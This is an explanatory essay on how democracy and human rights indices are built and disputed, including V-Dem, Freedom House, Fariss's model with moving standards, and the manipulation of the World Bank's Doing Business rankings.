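V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how much violence there was between civilians during a national election. The answers range from 0, for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, to 4, for none. A 2 means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country. The project tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). At least three of the five should normally be citizens or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret because some would be in danger at home and some governments would try to influence them.

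To combine the answers, V-Dem uses a *latent variable model*, a statistical model that estimates an unobserved quantity from several imperfect signs of it. Here the unobserved quantity is how peaceful the election was, and the signs are the experts' ratings. The model assumes that each expert perceives

true level + error

and gives the rating whose range contains the perceived level. Experts can differ in where their ranges begin and in how large their errors tend to be.

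Suppose an election's peacefulness runs from 0 to 100. Amina gives a 4 to any election above 80. Boris is stricter and gives a 4 only above 90, and a 3 between 70 and 90. If Amina rates an election 4 and Boris rates it 3, a plain average gives 3.5, as if they disagreed. But if neither made an error, both ratings fit an election between 80 and 90. The model accounts for such differences in strictness. It also gives less weight to unreliable experts, such as one who often raises a rating when everyone else lowers theirs.

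Most experts rate only one country, so it is hard to tell whether Boris is strict or just knows a more violent country. To help with this, about 12% of experts rate more than one. V-Dem also uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary cases that experts on different countries can all rate. If Boris gives a 3 to an imaginary election that most others rate 4, he is probably stricter than they are. The vignettes are optional, and experts who agree to rate them typically see vignettes for only a fifth of their questions.

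These links between countries are still sparse, so the model also relies on the assumption that experts' standards do not differ too much. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics such as age, sex and education predict an expert's ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, and experts judged their own countries more harshly than outsiders did. For each question, the model produces a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty, which is wider where experts disagree or few answered.

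### Adding and multiplying

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression, including access to alternative sources of information (E). The index is half a product and half a weighted average:

index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4).

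Elected officials and suffrage each have half the weight of the other components in the average, because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone.

| Component scores | Weighted average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Clean elections at 0.1, the other four at 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| All five at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

If the first country starts rigging its elections and becomes like the second, its weighted average falls by 22% but its product falls by 89%. The third country has the same weighted average as the second, but a higher index because none of its components is very weak.

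Coppedge and colleagues justify multiplying on the grounds that universal suffrage means little if the opposition cannot stand for election, and adding on the grounds that strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Switzerland did not have full suffrage before 1971, for example, but people without the vote could still protest, join associations and read independent newspapers, which made it less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini. The project found no strong reason to prefer either half, so it weights them equally. The choice of formula has little effect on how countries compare, since the index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas. It has more effect on the average score, which is lower when multiplication has more weight.

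The figures V-Dem publicizes most come from its Liberal Democracy Index. This combines electoral democracy (P) with a liberal component (L), which covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and parliament to check the government:

liberal democracy = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L.

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and a perfect liberal component would score 0.5 overall. Without the exponent it would score 0.625, so excellent courts would make up for more of the weakness in its elections. V-Dem uses the same expert answers for dozens of other indices, including one of government accountability.

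### Freedom House's checklist

Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, uses a simpler method. Its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a total score out of 100. Political rights account for 40 points and civil liberties for 60. Freedom House weights the two totals equally when it decides whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so a point for political rights affects the label more than a point for civil liberties.

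According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026), 134 analysts and 28 advisers worked on the latest edition. Analysts propose scores and defend them at review meetings, and the published score is a consensus. The meetings are a sensible safeguard because participants can challenge a colleague who seems too strict, but readers cannot see how much the participants disagreed. Freedom House (2024) acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

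Freedom House adds up the points from its 25 questions, so a country that scores 0 on three and 4 on the other 22 gets 88 out of 100, whichever three it fails. In a 2002 review of democracy measures, Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen objected that Freedom House had no clearly specified concept of democracy, asked overlapping questions and did not justify its scoring rule. Even so, V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's scores for political rights.

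### The 2026 reports

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that scores fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35. It was the 20th year in a row in which more countries declined than improved. This streak is based on the number of countries that changed, so it does not show how far freedom has fallen. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout. Partly Free countries were much less stable. Nineteen became Not Free, while nine became Free and remain so.

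V-Dem's conclusions are bleaker. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's population, and 87 democracies. They find that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Freedom of expression is the worst affected area. Their estimate of the global decline in liberal democracy depends on how they average the countries.

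| Weighting | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024), the political scientists Levitsky and Way had already objected to V-Dem's emphasis on population-weighted figures. They argued that these figures depend heavily on India and that V-Dem began to feature them only when they made the world look worse. By V-Dem's count at the time, the number of democracies had fallen only from 96 in 2017 to 90 in 2022, and was still about twice the 44 of 1986. Population weighting is reasonable for describing how most people are governed, but it is less suitable for judging whether democracies in general are failing, because a change of government in India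 can outweigh changes in dozens of smaller countries.

Freedom House and V-Dem agree that democracy in the United States has declined, but not on how much. Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points for 2025, to 81, down from 93 in 2005. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965, and dropped from 20th to 51st in the world in a single year. The biggest change was in the score for Congress's ability to check the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61. V-Dem's experts re-score elections only in national election years, so the 2025 figure still uses their ratings of the 2024 elections, and the 2026 midterms will affect the next edition.

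### Facts that show little decline

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) questioned whether democracy had declined globally at all. They looked for facts that do not require an expert's judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of decline over the previous decade. They considered two explanations for why expert scores differed. Leaders may be undermining democracy in subtle ways that such facts do not capture, or experts may have become harsher as the news filled with stories about backsliding.

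The suspicion that experts have become harsher is hard to dismiss, because V-Dem's model cannot fully correct for *standard drift*, a change over time in how strictly people judge the same conduct. The model can adjust for Boris if he has always been strict. But if Amina, Boris and all their colleagues raised their standards by 10 points in the same year, the model would probably show elections becoming more violent. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include several leaders of V-Dem, concede this in their reply to Little and Meng, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*.

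Knutsen and colleagues favor the explanation that elected leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways, mainly by gradually concentrating power and pressuring courts, journalists and civil society. These leaders seldom need to stuff ballot boxes. V-Dem's data fit this account, since ratings for censorship and repression of civil society have worsened much more often than ratings for vote buying. Knutsen and colleagues add that a factual indicator can become less closely linked to democracy, as Goodhart's law would predict. For example, one test for election fraud looks for suspicious patterns in the digits of reported vote counts, because officials who invent results tend to favor certain numbers. Once researchers publicized the test, officials could avoid detection by choosing digits at random.

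Factual indicators also involve some judgement. In a database of elections that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, but on only 58% for the hardest question. Still, anyone can check which party won an election, whereas nobody outside V-Dem can ask an expert to explain a rating. For example, Levitsky and Way could only guess why V-Dem rated Ukraine as less democratic after protesters toppled an autocratic president in 2014. V-Dem publishes every individual rating, so other researchers can reanalyse the numbers, but they cannot examine the reasons behind them.

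### The objective index

Little and Meng combined 12 of their indicators into an index to show the overall trend. The indicators include suffrage, the ruling party's share of seats, and whether the constitution limits how long a leader can serve. Knutsen and colleagues checked how individual countries scored. China had a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017. That period includes 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when China scored 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral index. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. China's score fell in 2018 only because Xi Jinping abolished constitutional term limits. Turkey's best score, 0.95, was for 1980, the year of a military coup.

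Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, replied in April 2024 that they meant their index only to summarize global trends, and that it is not a democracy score and nobody should use it to compare countries. This is a partial defence, since random errors in individual countries would largely cancel out in a global average. But Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the yearly country records lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps were more common where V-Dem showed democracy declining. A global average that leaves out many of the declining countries will tend to look too stable.

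Little and Meng's main finding does not depend on the index, however. They point out that none of their critics disputed that electoral competition had held steady. If leaders have weakened people's rights, it is puzzling that they are not staying in power longer. Perhaps attempts to undermine democracy have not become more common, or voters punish leaders who make them. Levitsky and Way go further, arguing that a large loss of civil liberties would almost certainly have made governments harder to defeat, so any decline must have been modest.

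### Tests for growing pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs that experts had become more pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100, whereas widespread pessimism should have lowered scores in most countries. Shared pessimism should also make scores in different countries move together from year to year, but over the past century the yearly changes have, if anything, become less alike.

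These results are good evidence against a bias that affects all countries equally, but weaker evidence against one that mainly affects countries in the news, where experts read the most about backsliding.

V-Dem's experts can also revise their old ratings when they add new ones, so those who had become pessimistic might lower their earlier scores. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the 23 expert-coded indicators behind the electoral index. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any indicator, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. But this comparison could miss experts who had become stricter without noticing, since they would have no reason to revise their old scores.

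A further test examined disagreement between experts. Disagreement about election boycotts, which are easy to observe, followed no clear pattern. On the more subjective question of whether elections were free and fair, experts disagreed most about recent years and less democratic countries. Knutsen and colleagues treat disagreement as only a weak sign of bias, and it would not reveal a bias that all the experts shared.

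Little and Meng welcomed these efforts but replied that none directly tested for the bias they had proposed. Several V-Dem researchers then designed an experiment, with comments from Little and Meng. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 volunteers, about 20% of V-Dem's experts in 2024. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Roughly half, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. The others rated their own country first. Everyone also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. On the scale below, 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement.

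| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts significantly gloomier about restaurants but not about democracy in their own countries. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood out of judgements about their own subject. But the experiment does not show that experts resist the mood any better when judging democracy than when judging restaurants, because the interval for the effect on democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. Most of the experts were also already pessimistic, so one more question about global democracy may not have changed how they felt.

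Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings those experts had already given to V-Dem. After adjusting for differences between countries, they found that experts who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded somewhat larger declines between 2012 and 2023. On the indicators in the Liberal Democracy Index, holding the most pessimistic rather than the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of 0.09 in the recorded change, on a scale from −1 to 1. For experts' views of their own countries, the difference was 0.16. The researchers therefore think global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

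This effect is small, but if pessimism lowered the experts' ratings, it could account for their whole average decline of 0.03. The experts' average view of the global trend was 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a neutral view, and that difference of 0.32 multiplied by 0.09 is about 0.03. The causation may run the other way, since experts who watch their own country get worse may become gloomier about the world. A bias this small also could not explain falls as large as the recent one in the United States.

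Little and Meng also complained that researchers had announced a global decline without showing that it was statistically significant. V-Dem now reports that its simple country average has been significantly below its 2012 peak since 2020. This answers part of the complaint, but V-Dem's margins of error account only for disagreement among experts and missing answers, and would not reveal a drift that all experts share. The case for decline is therefore stronger for particular countries than for the world average. According to Nord and colleagues, Levitsky, who in 2024 thought the alarm about global democracy was overdone, now describes the United States as a type of authoritarian regime.

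### Objectivity as coherence

In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) thinks the dispute between V-Dem and its critics Little and Meng rests on too narrow an idea of objectivity. People can call a person objective for being detached, a method for being reliable, or an account for being accurate. She argues that Little and Meng focus on whether the experts are detached, and that V-Dem responds with better methods. This leaves open whether a measure represents democracy accurately, which is hard to show when people disagree about what democracy is.

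Crasnow draws a lesson from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. People began with the sensation of heat, which is unreliable. To calibrate a thermometer, scientists had to know how temperature relates to pressure and volume, but they needed a thermometer to find out. They used imperfect instruments to learn more, then used what they learned to improve the instruments. Measures of democracy could develop the same way, starting from political theory instead of a sensation.

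On this view, a measure has *coherence objectivity* if it fits with theories of democracy, with what researchers observe, and with the successful use of their findings. Crasnow's example is the finding that democracies do not go to war with each other. If a new measure classified two warring countries as democracies, its designers would need a compelling explanation. By the same reasoning, China's perfect score in 1989 is a strong objection to using Little and Meng's index as a measure of democracy, which they themselves warn against. But anyone who claims that democracy has declined steeply worldwide also needs to explain why governments have kept losing elections at a steady rate.

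Coherence is most convincing when the lines of evidence are independent, but here they often are not. V-Dem's experts and Freedom House's analysts follow much of the same news, so their scores could agree because both groups made the same mistake. Researchers also need some measure of democracy to establish that democracies do not fight each other, so that finding is a less independent check on such measures than it seems. Crasnow does not claim to have vindicated V-Dem or settled whether democracy is declining.

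Crasnow also wants researchers to acknowledge the values behind their measures. At a 2023 conference, one participant pointed out that autocratic rulers had cited Little and Meng's work as evidence that reports of backsliding were exaggerated. That is a good reason to present such findings carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

Evidence that depends less on expert judgment would help more. Little and Meng suggest worldwide counts of attacks on judicial independence, records of which media outlets governments own, and computer analysis of how much criticism newspapers print. If newspapers in the 32 declining countries now printed less criticism of their governments than in 2012, pessimism among experts could not explain the drop.

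## Human rights scores and rising standards

V-Dem's model cannot fully correct for experts who all become stricter at the same time. Human rights scores have the same weakness, and political scientists disagree about whether it has hidden a worldwide improvement.

The most widely used scores cover a narrow set of abuses by the state: killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Researchers call protection from these abuses *physical integrity rights*. Because governments try to hide them, researchers depend on organizations that investigate the abuses, mainly Amnesty International and the US State Department, which publish yearly reports on countries around the world.

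### How coders grade a report

Two datasets turn these reports into numbers. The Political Terror Scale has five levels. At level 1, the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. At level 4, murder, disappearance and torture are common, but mainly affect people who take an interest in politics. At level 5, the terror extends to everyone. According to the scale's *Documentation*, coders must set aside their own impressions of a country and treat each report as accurate and complete. They pay close attention to adjectives, treating "widespread" torture as more serious than "reports" of torture, and "systematic" torture as worse still. A coder who hesitates between two levels should choose the less severe one.

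The CIRI data, named after the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards, score the four abuses separately. A country gets 0 for an abuse that is frequent, 1 if there is some and 2 if there is none. If a report describes frequent torture, a few political prisoners and no killings or disappearances, the country scores 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 out of 8. CIRI's coders use both organizations' reports and give Amnesty's precedence, whereas the Political Terror Scale publishes a separate score for each report.

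These rules help coders to grade the same report in the same way. They do nothing about changes in the reports themselves.

From the late 1970s to 2010, the world averages on both scales hardly moved, even though democracy had spread and many more organizations were campaigning against torture. Either these changes had achieved very little, or something was wrong with the scores.

### How a flat score can hide better conduct

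The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the scores were misleading because monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. This is a case of standard drift over decades, rather than the centuries that histories of moral progress cover.

In the 1960s and 1970s, Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners. It did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had often made opponents disappear before then. Legal definitions have also widened. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it could in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously called "inhuman and degrading treatment".

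The State Department's reports on Guatemala grew from 3,930 words in 1981 to 32,064 in 2001, and the section on torture grew from 329 words to 3,669. CIRI's coders rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less common in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have increased after 1991, or the longer report may have described cases that a shorter one would have omitted.

The scores alone cannot settle this. In a hypothetical country, the 1985 and 2005 reports each describe ten cases of torture, and CIRI gives the country a 1 in both years.

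| Account | Year | Actual cases | Share that monitors find | Cases in the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct improved and monitors looked harder | 1985 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| | 2005 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| Nothing changed | 1985 | 40 | 25% | 10 | 1 |
| | 2005 | 40 | 25% | 10 | 1 |

Torture falls by 80% in the first account and not at all in the second, yet the reports and scores are identical. More coders, or more careful ones, would not help determine which account is correct. That would require knowing how many cases the monitors missed in 1985, for example from prison records or interviews with former prisoners.

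### A model with a moving standard

Fariss built a latent variable model in which the standard can change. A country gets a particular score in year t if

Lₜ < βθ + ε < Uₜ.

Here θ is the country's true respect for physical integrity rights, β is how closely the indicator follows it, and ε is random error. Lₜ and Uₜ are the lower and upper cutoffs for that score. Earlier models used the same cutoffs every year. Fariss let them change over time for eight indicators from the yearly reports, including those from CIRI and the Political Terror Scale.

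The formula has the same ambiguity as the invented country, because the score does not change if βθ and both cutoffs rise by the same amount. The model therefore needs some indicators with fixed cutoffs. For these, Fariss used five historical records of genocide, mass killing and political executions, each of which gives a yes or no for a country in a given year.

He treated these event-based records as an anchor for two reasons. Massacres are harder to hide than torture in a cell. Researchers also update the records when historians or truth commissions uncover new evidence, while nobody revises old State Department reports. The records may still be slightly inconsistent over time. Better access to countries probably makes recent killings easier to detect, which would hide some improvement. But historians have had less time to uncover recent killings, which would exaggerate the improvement.

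The model shows little change in average respect for these rights with fixed cutoffs, but with moving cutoffs it shows a decline from 1949 to a low in the 1970s, then improvement until 2010, when the data end. The version with moving cutoffs also fits the data better, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a statistic where lower is better and a gap of 10 is already substantial. This is good evidence that the report-based scores and the killing records diverged, but weaker evidence of why, since killings could have become rarer while torture continued as before.

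The choice of model also affects what researchers conclude about treaties. Earlier studies found that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture treated people worse than similar countries that had not, which suggested that abusive governments were signing it as cover. When Fariss replaced the old scores with his new ones, ratification was associated with better treatment instead. The difference between the two results is statistically clear, but the new association is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Fariss also did not design the comparison to show whether the treaty changes what governments do.

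### The challenge from Cingranelli and Filippov

Cingranelli, who helped create the CIRI data, and Filippov rejected the finding in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They objected that Fariss's model gives great weight to rare mass killings and little to torture and political imprisonment, which are far more common. In one test, they kept the killing records but replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers. They generated these numbers in several ways, described in the *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, and all produced a similar improving trend. When they gave every type of abuse equal influence, the improvement disappeared.

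The result with random numbers follows from how the model works. Because the cutoffs for report-based scores can move every year, they absorb almost any change in the world average of those scores. The scores still help to show that one country is more abusive than another in the same year, but they contribute very little to the trend over time, which comes almost entirely from the indicators with fixed cutoffs. Fariss's main result is therefore mostly a finding about mass killing, and it applies to torture only if the two rise and fall together.

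In his reply, *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019), Fariss argued that the changing standard he meant is the one monitors apply when they write the reports, and that his critics had concentrated instead on how academics code them. He added simulations and new versions of the model, which again showed improvement.

He is right that consistent coding cannot rule out a change in the reports, but that does not show that torture declined along with massacres. A government under foreign pressure could stop shooting villagers and go on beating prisoners, because beatings attract less attention. The alternative model also has a problem, because it gives the report-based scores equal influence while holding their standard fixed. This assumes that monitors judged 1981 and 2010 alike, which the Guatemalan reports make hard to believe.

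Political imprisonment offers a partial check. Amnesty has documented it from the beginning, so monitors had less room to expand their search. In Fariss's model, the cutoffs for CIRI's imprisonment score show no trend over time. If the standard stayed the same while respect for rights improved, the imprisonment scores must have tended to improve too. This is modest evidence that at least one common abuse declined along with mass killing.

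For torture, the best test would be to judge old and new evidence by one standard. Researchers could remove the dates from case files from the 1980s and from recent years, mix them together, and ask today's monitors to grade them all. This would show whether monitors now count more acts as torture. To find cases missing from these files, researchers would need police archives or interviews with people who were in custody in different decades.

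### The cut to the State Department's reports

Monitors can also start to report less. Congress has required the State Department's reports since the 1970s, originally to help it withhold aid from governments that grossly violate human rights. Embassy officers write the first drafts and officials in Washington edit them. The early reports were thin, and some in the department worried about criticizing allies in public. But many observers came to see later reports as more authoritative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025).

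In August 2025, the Trump administration released the State Department's annual human rights reports for 2024. They were about a third as long as the previous year's, according to an NPR analysis (*State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, Michigan Public, 2025). The department had cut sections on fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly and elections. Under an internal memo, editors were to keep only one "illustrative incident" for each remaining kind of abuse, however common it was. A department spokesperson told Axios that the changes removed redundancy and made the reports easier to read (*State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports*, 2025).

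Coders who score countries from these reports now have less information. If a report describes one beaten prisoner, they cannot tell whether there were hundreds more. Yet the world average on the Political Terror Scale, where higher numbers mean more abuse, barely changed. The averages below use the number of countries and territories at each level in the Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024), which covers 2023, and in the project's next release, which covers 2024.

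| Reports graded | Average for 2023 | Average for 2024 | Countries and territories, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 2.40 | 2.36 | 198 |
| Amnesty International | 2.67 | 2.65 | 153 |
| Human Rights Watch | 3.15 | 3.16 | 104 |

One likely reason is that US law requires the reports to cover gross violations such as torture and arbitrary detention, so the cuts fell most heavily on rights that the scale does not measure. The cuts still removed some relevant evidence, including the sections on prison conditions, according to Freedom House. A steady world average can also hide opposite changes in individual countries. El Salvador's report shrank by more than 75%, and its summary now states that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". The reports on Britain and Germany became harsher, according to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism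 of El Salvador*.

Uneven changes of this kind are a serious problem for Fariss's method because his cutoffs vary from year to year but are the same for every country in a given year. The model could adjust if the State Department became more lenient towards everyone, but if officials become more lenient towards friendly governments and stricter towards others, that difference will appear in the model's scores as a difference in conduct.

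Politics also influenced the reports before 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former assistant secretary of state for human rights calls the new reports generally honest and complains that earlier ones gave too much space to Israel and to causes the government of the day favored. But for decades the reports covered broadly the same range of topics, which made it easier to compare one year with the next.

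The next edition may be even harder to compare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026), the State Department reportedly told embassies to cover diversity policies, abortion and mass migration. That edition was legally due by 25 February 2026, but the department had not released it as of 2 July.

Amnesty's reports can replace some of the missing information, and a country whose Amnesty and State Department scores on the Political Terror Scale suddenly diverge deserves a closer look. But the State Department covers 45 more countries and territories than Amnesty. Scores for the places Amnesty leaves out depend heavily on the US government continuing to report on them candidly.

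### Asking practitioners directly

The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, an independent project based in New Zealand, scores civil and political rights by surveying human rights practitioners rather than grading published reports. These practitioners include lawyers, journalists and staff of campaign groups who follow events in a particular country. A statistical model combines their answers into scores with margins of uncertainty.

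Surveying human rights practitioners makes the scores much less dependent on what an embassy decides to write. A lawyer who visits prisons every week may also know about abuses that never appear in an international report. But practitioners are hardest to reach where repression is worst, and some may be afraid to answer even a confidential survey. People who campaign against torture may also judge a government more severely than other observers, although they often have the best evidence.

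Practitioners' standards can drift too. A lawyer who has seen the worst abuses end may begin to give low scores for conduct that once seemed minor. Asking practitioners to rate the same imaginary cases every year, like the vignettes V-Dem uses to compare its experts, would help detect this. If their ratings became harsher, researchers could estimate how far the standard had moved. The vignettes would not show whether practitioners were also hearing about a larger share of real abuses. The survey also began only in the late 2010s, too late to settle what happened between the 1970s and 2010.

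## Doing Business and falsified growth figures

Human rights scores can mislead even when their compilers are honest, but other measures mislead because somebody wants a better result. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared enough about their rank to try to influence it in several ways, as Goodhart's law would predict. Governments are also tempted to falsify growth figures, but researchers can check these against independent evidence.

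### How the index ranked countries

The World Bank published Doing Business from 2004 to 2019, eventually covering about 190 countries. To make the countries comparable, its staff asked local experts, many of them lawyers, about an imaginary company, usually a domestically owned firm in the country's largest business city. The company made ceramic flower pots in the questions about tax and ran a hotel in the questions about insolvency. The experts estimated, for example, how many days the company would need to register if it followed every rule.

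*Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review commissioned by the World Bank, describes how Bank staff scored each country. They rated 41 components from 0 for the worst value to 100 for the best, then averaged the components into ten indicators and the indicators into a total, with equal weights at each stage. If the worst time to register a company is 100 days and the best is zero, a government that cuts the time from 30 days to 20 gains 10 points on that component. With four components in the indicator, the country's total rises by only 0.25 points. But many countries had similar totals, so small gains could change a country's rank. In the 2018 edition of the rankings, just under one extra point moved China up seven places.

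The experts described the rules on paper, which can differ greatly from what companies experience. In its Enterprise Surveys, the Bank also asks business owners how long they waited for a licence. Alfaro and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison in which the two sources' figures for the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated. The Bank used experts because they cost less to survey and know the regulations, but for 14% of the combinations of country and topic, it had only one or two of them.

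### How governments pursued a better rank

The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, by a member of the review panel, reports that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, set up a government unit to maximize the country's Doing Business score. It also reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, campaigned for re-election on India's rise in the index. The World Bank counted 3,800 reforms in the areas the index covered and used the index to justify, design or monitor projects worth $15.5 billion in loans.

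Some of these reforms probably helped companies by removing pointless forms. Others may have changed little outside the index. The experts had to count at least one day for every step that a company could not complete online, so a government could cut the recorded time by merging two steps, even if companies waited as long as before. Alfaro and colleagues heard that some countries looked for minor technical changes of this kind. They also cite a 2014 review of a decade of reforms meant to help very small firms register, most of which led to a modest increase in registered firms at best. The weak results do not prove that the governments were only trying to improve their rank, since the governments may have expected the reforms to do more.

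Countries could also pay the Bank for advice on improving their scores. China and Saudi Arabia both had such arrangements, so the Bank earned fees from governments it was grading.

### The altered data

In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business. The Bank suspended the index and found improper changes to the data for four countries. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The details below come from the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

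| Country | Edition | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Better scores for starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes | Rose from 85th to 78th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | An extra point for legal rights in lending and less time to comply with a sales tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Less time to comply with a similar tax | No change in rank |
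| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms not counted | Left the list of most improved countries |

The changes to China's figures came after staff had approved the report for printing, with China seven places lower than the year before. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would rank if its figures included Hong Kong's. It would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea. Staff next considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average of the two, but the same rule would have helped other countries. A small group then looked for figures they could plausibly question and change with the least damage to the rest of the report. Changing three of them returned China to 78th place, its rank the year before.

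The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on 16 September, the day it released the WilmerHale report.

### What the people accused dispute

The evidence that the changes were improper is stronger than the evidence about who was responsible. The Bank had already concluded in its own review that neither the index's method nor any new information justified them. Its auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight had complied. Two former chief economists of the Bank, Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, have nevertheless suggested that the changes for China were legitimate judgement calls.

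Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, pressured staff to improve China's rank while the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. Georgieva, who became head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019, told IMF staff that this was "not true," according to Reuters' *'Not true': IMF chief Georgieva denies pro-China pressure on World Bank report*. She also denies any link between the ranking and the capital increase, and says she blocked the proposal to add Hong Kong's data, which the investigators agree she did.

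Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report. The investigators did not believe him, because emails and the Bank's building records contradicted his account. They also did not believe his claim that a manager on the team had decided to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms. He defended that decision as correct, although his staff had checked the data and confirmed most of it. Kim said that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes.

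The IMF's board reviewed the case in October 2021 and kept Georgieva in her post. It found that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, according to *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021). The board was judging her conduct, so its decision does not vindicate the figures. The case against the figures holds even if nobody ordered a false one, because staff tried several alternatives and stopped when China's rank improved. Such a search biases the result even if each choice is defensible, because nobody looks equally hard for reasons to lower the score.

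### Different failures and different remedies

Doing Business failed in at least three ways, and no single remedy would have prevented them all. The first was that governments reformed only what the index measured, for example by shortening the registration procedure while companies waited as long as before. The data can be accurate in such cases, so an audit would find nothing wrong, and a survey of real companies would work better.

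Another problem was altered data, as in China's case. The World Bank never released the experts' individual answers. Publishing them, along with the calculations that turned them into scores, would have let outsiders notice that the published figures did not follow from the answers.

The third was influence over the people who compile the measure. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues they believed officials in several countries had instructed the local experts how to answer. Publishing the raw answers would not expose this, because the answers would already be wrong. The panel recommended keeping every expert anonymous, choosing them at random from a larger pool, and banning paid advice about the index. It also wanted to abolish the overall ranking, as an earlier review had urged in 2013. The Bank had refused, arguing that the ranking attracted attention and encouraged governments to discuss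 reform.

The World Bank's *Business Ready* (2024), the successor to Doing Business, addresses some of these problems. It separately scores regulations, public services and how efficiently businesses can operate in practice, and considers the interests of workers and consumers as well as firms. According to ThePrint, Hungary led the first edition on regulations, Estonia on public services and Singapore on efficiency. The Bank has also published a manual of procedures and safeguards, whereas staff who objected to late changes in Doing Business could not point to a written rule against them.

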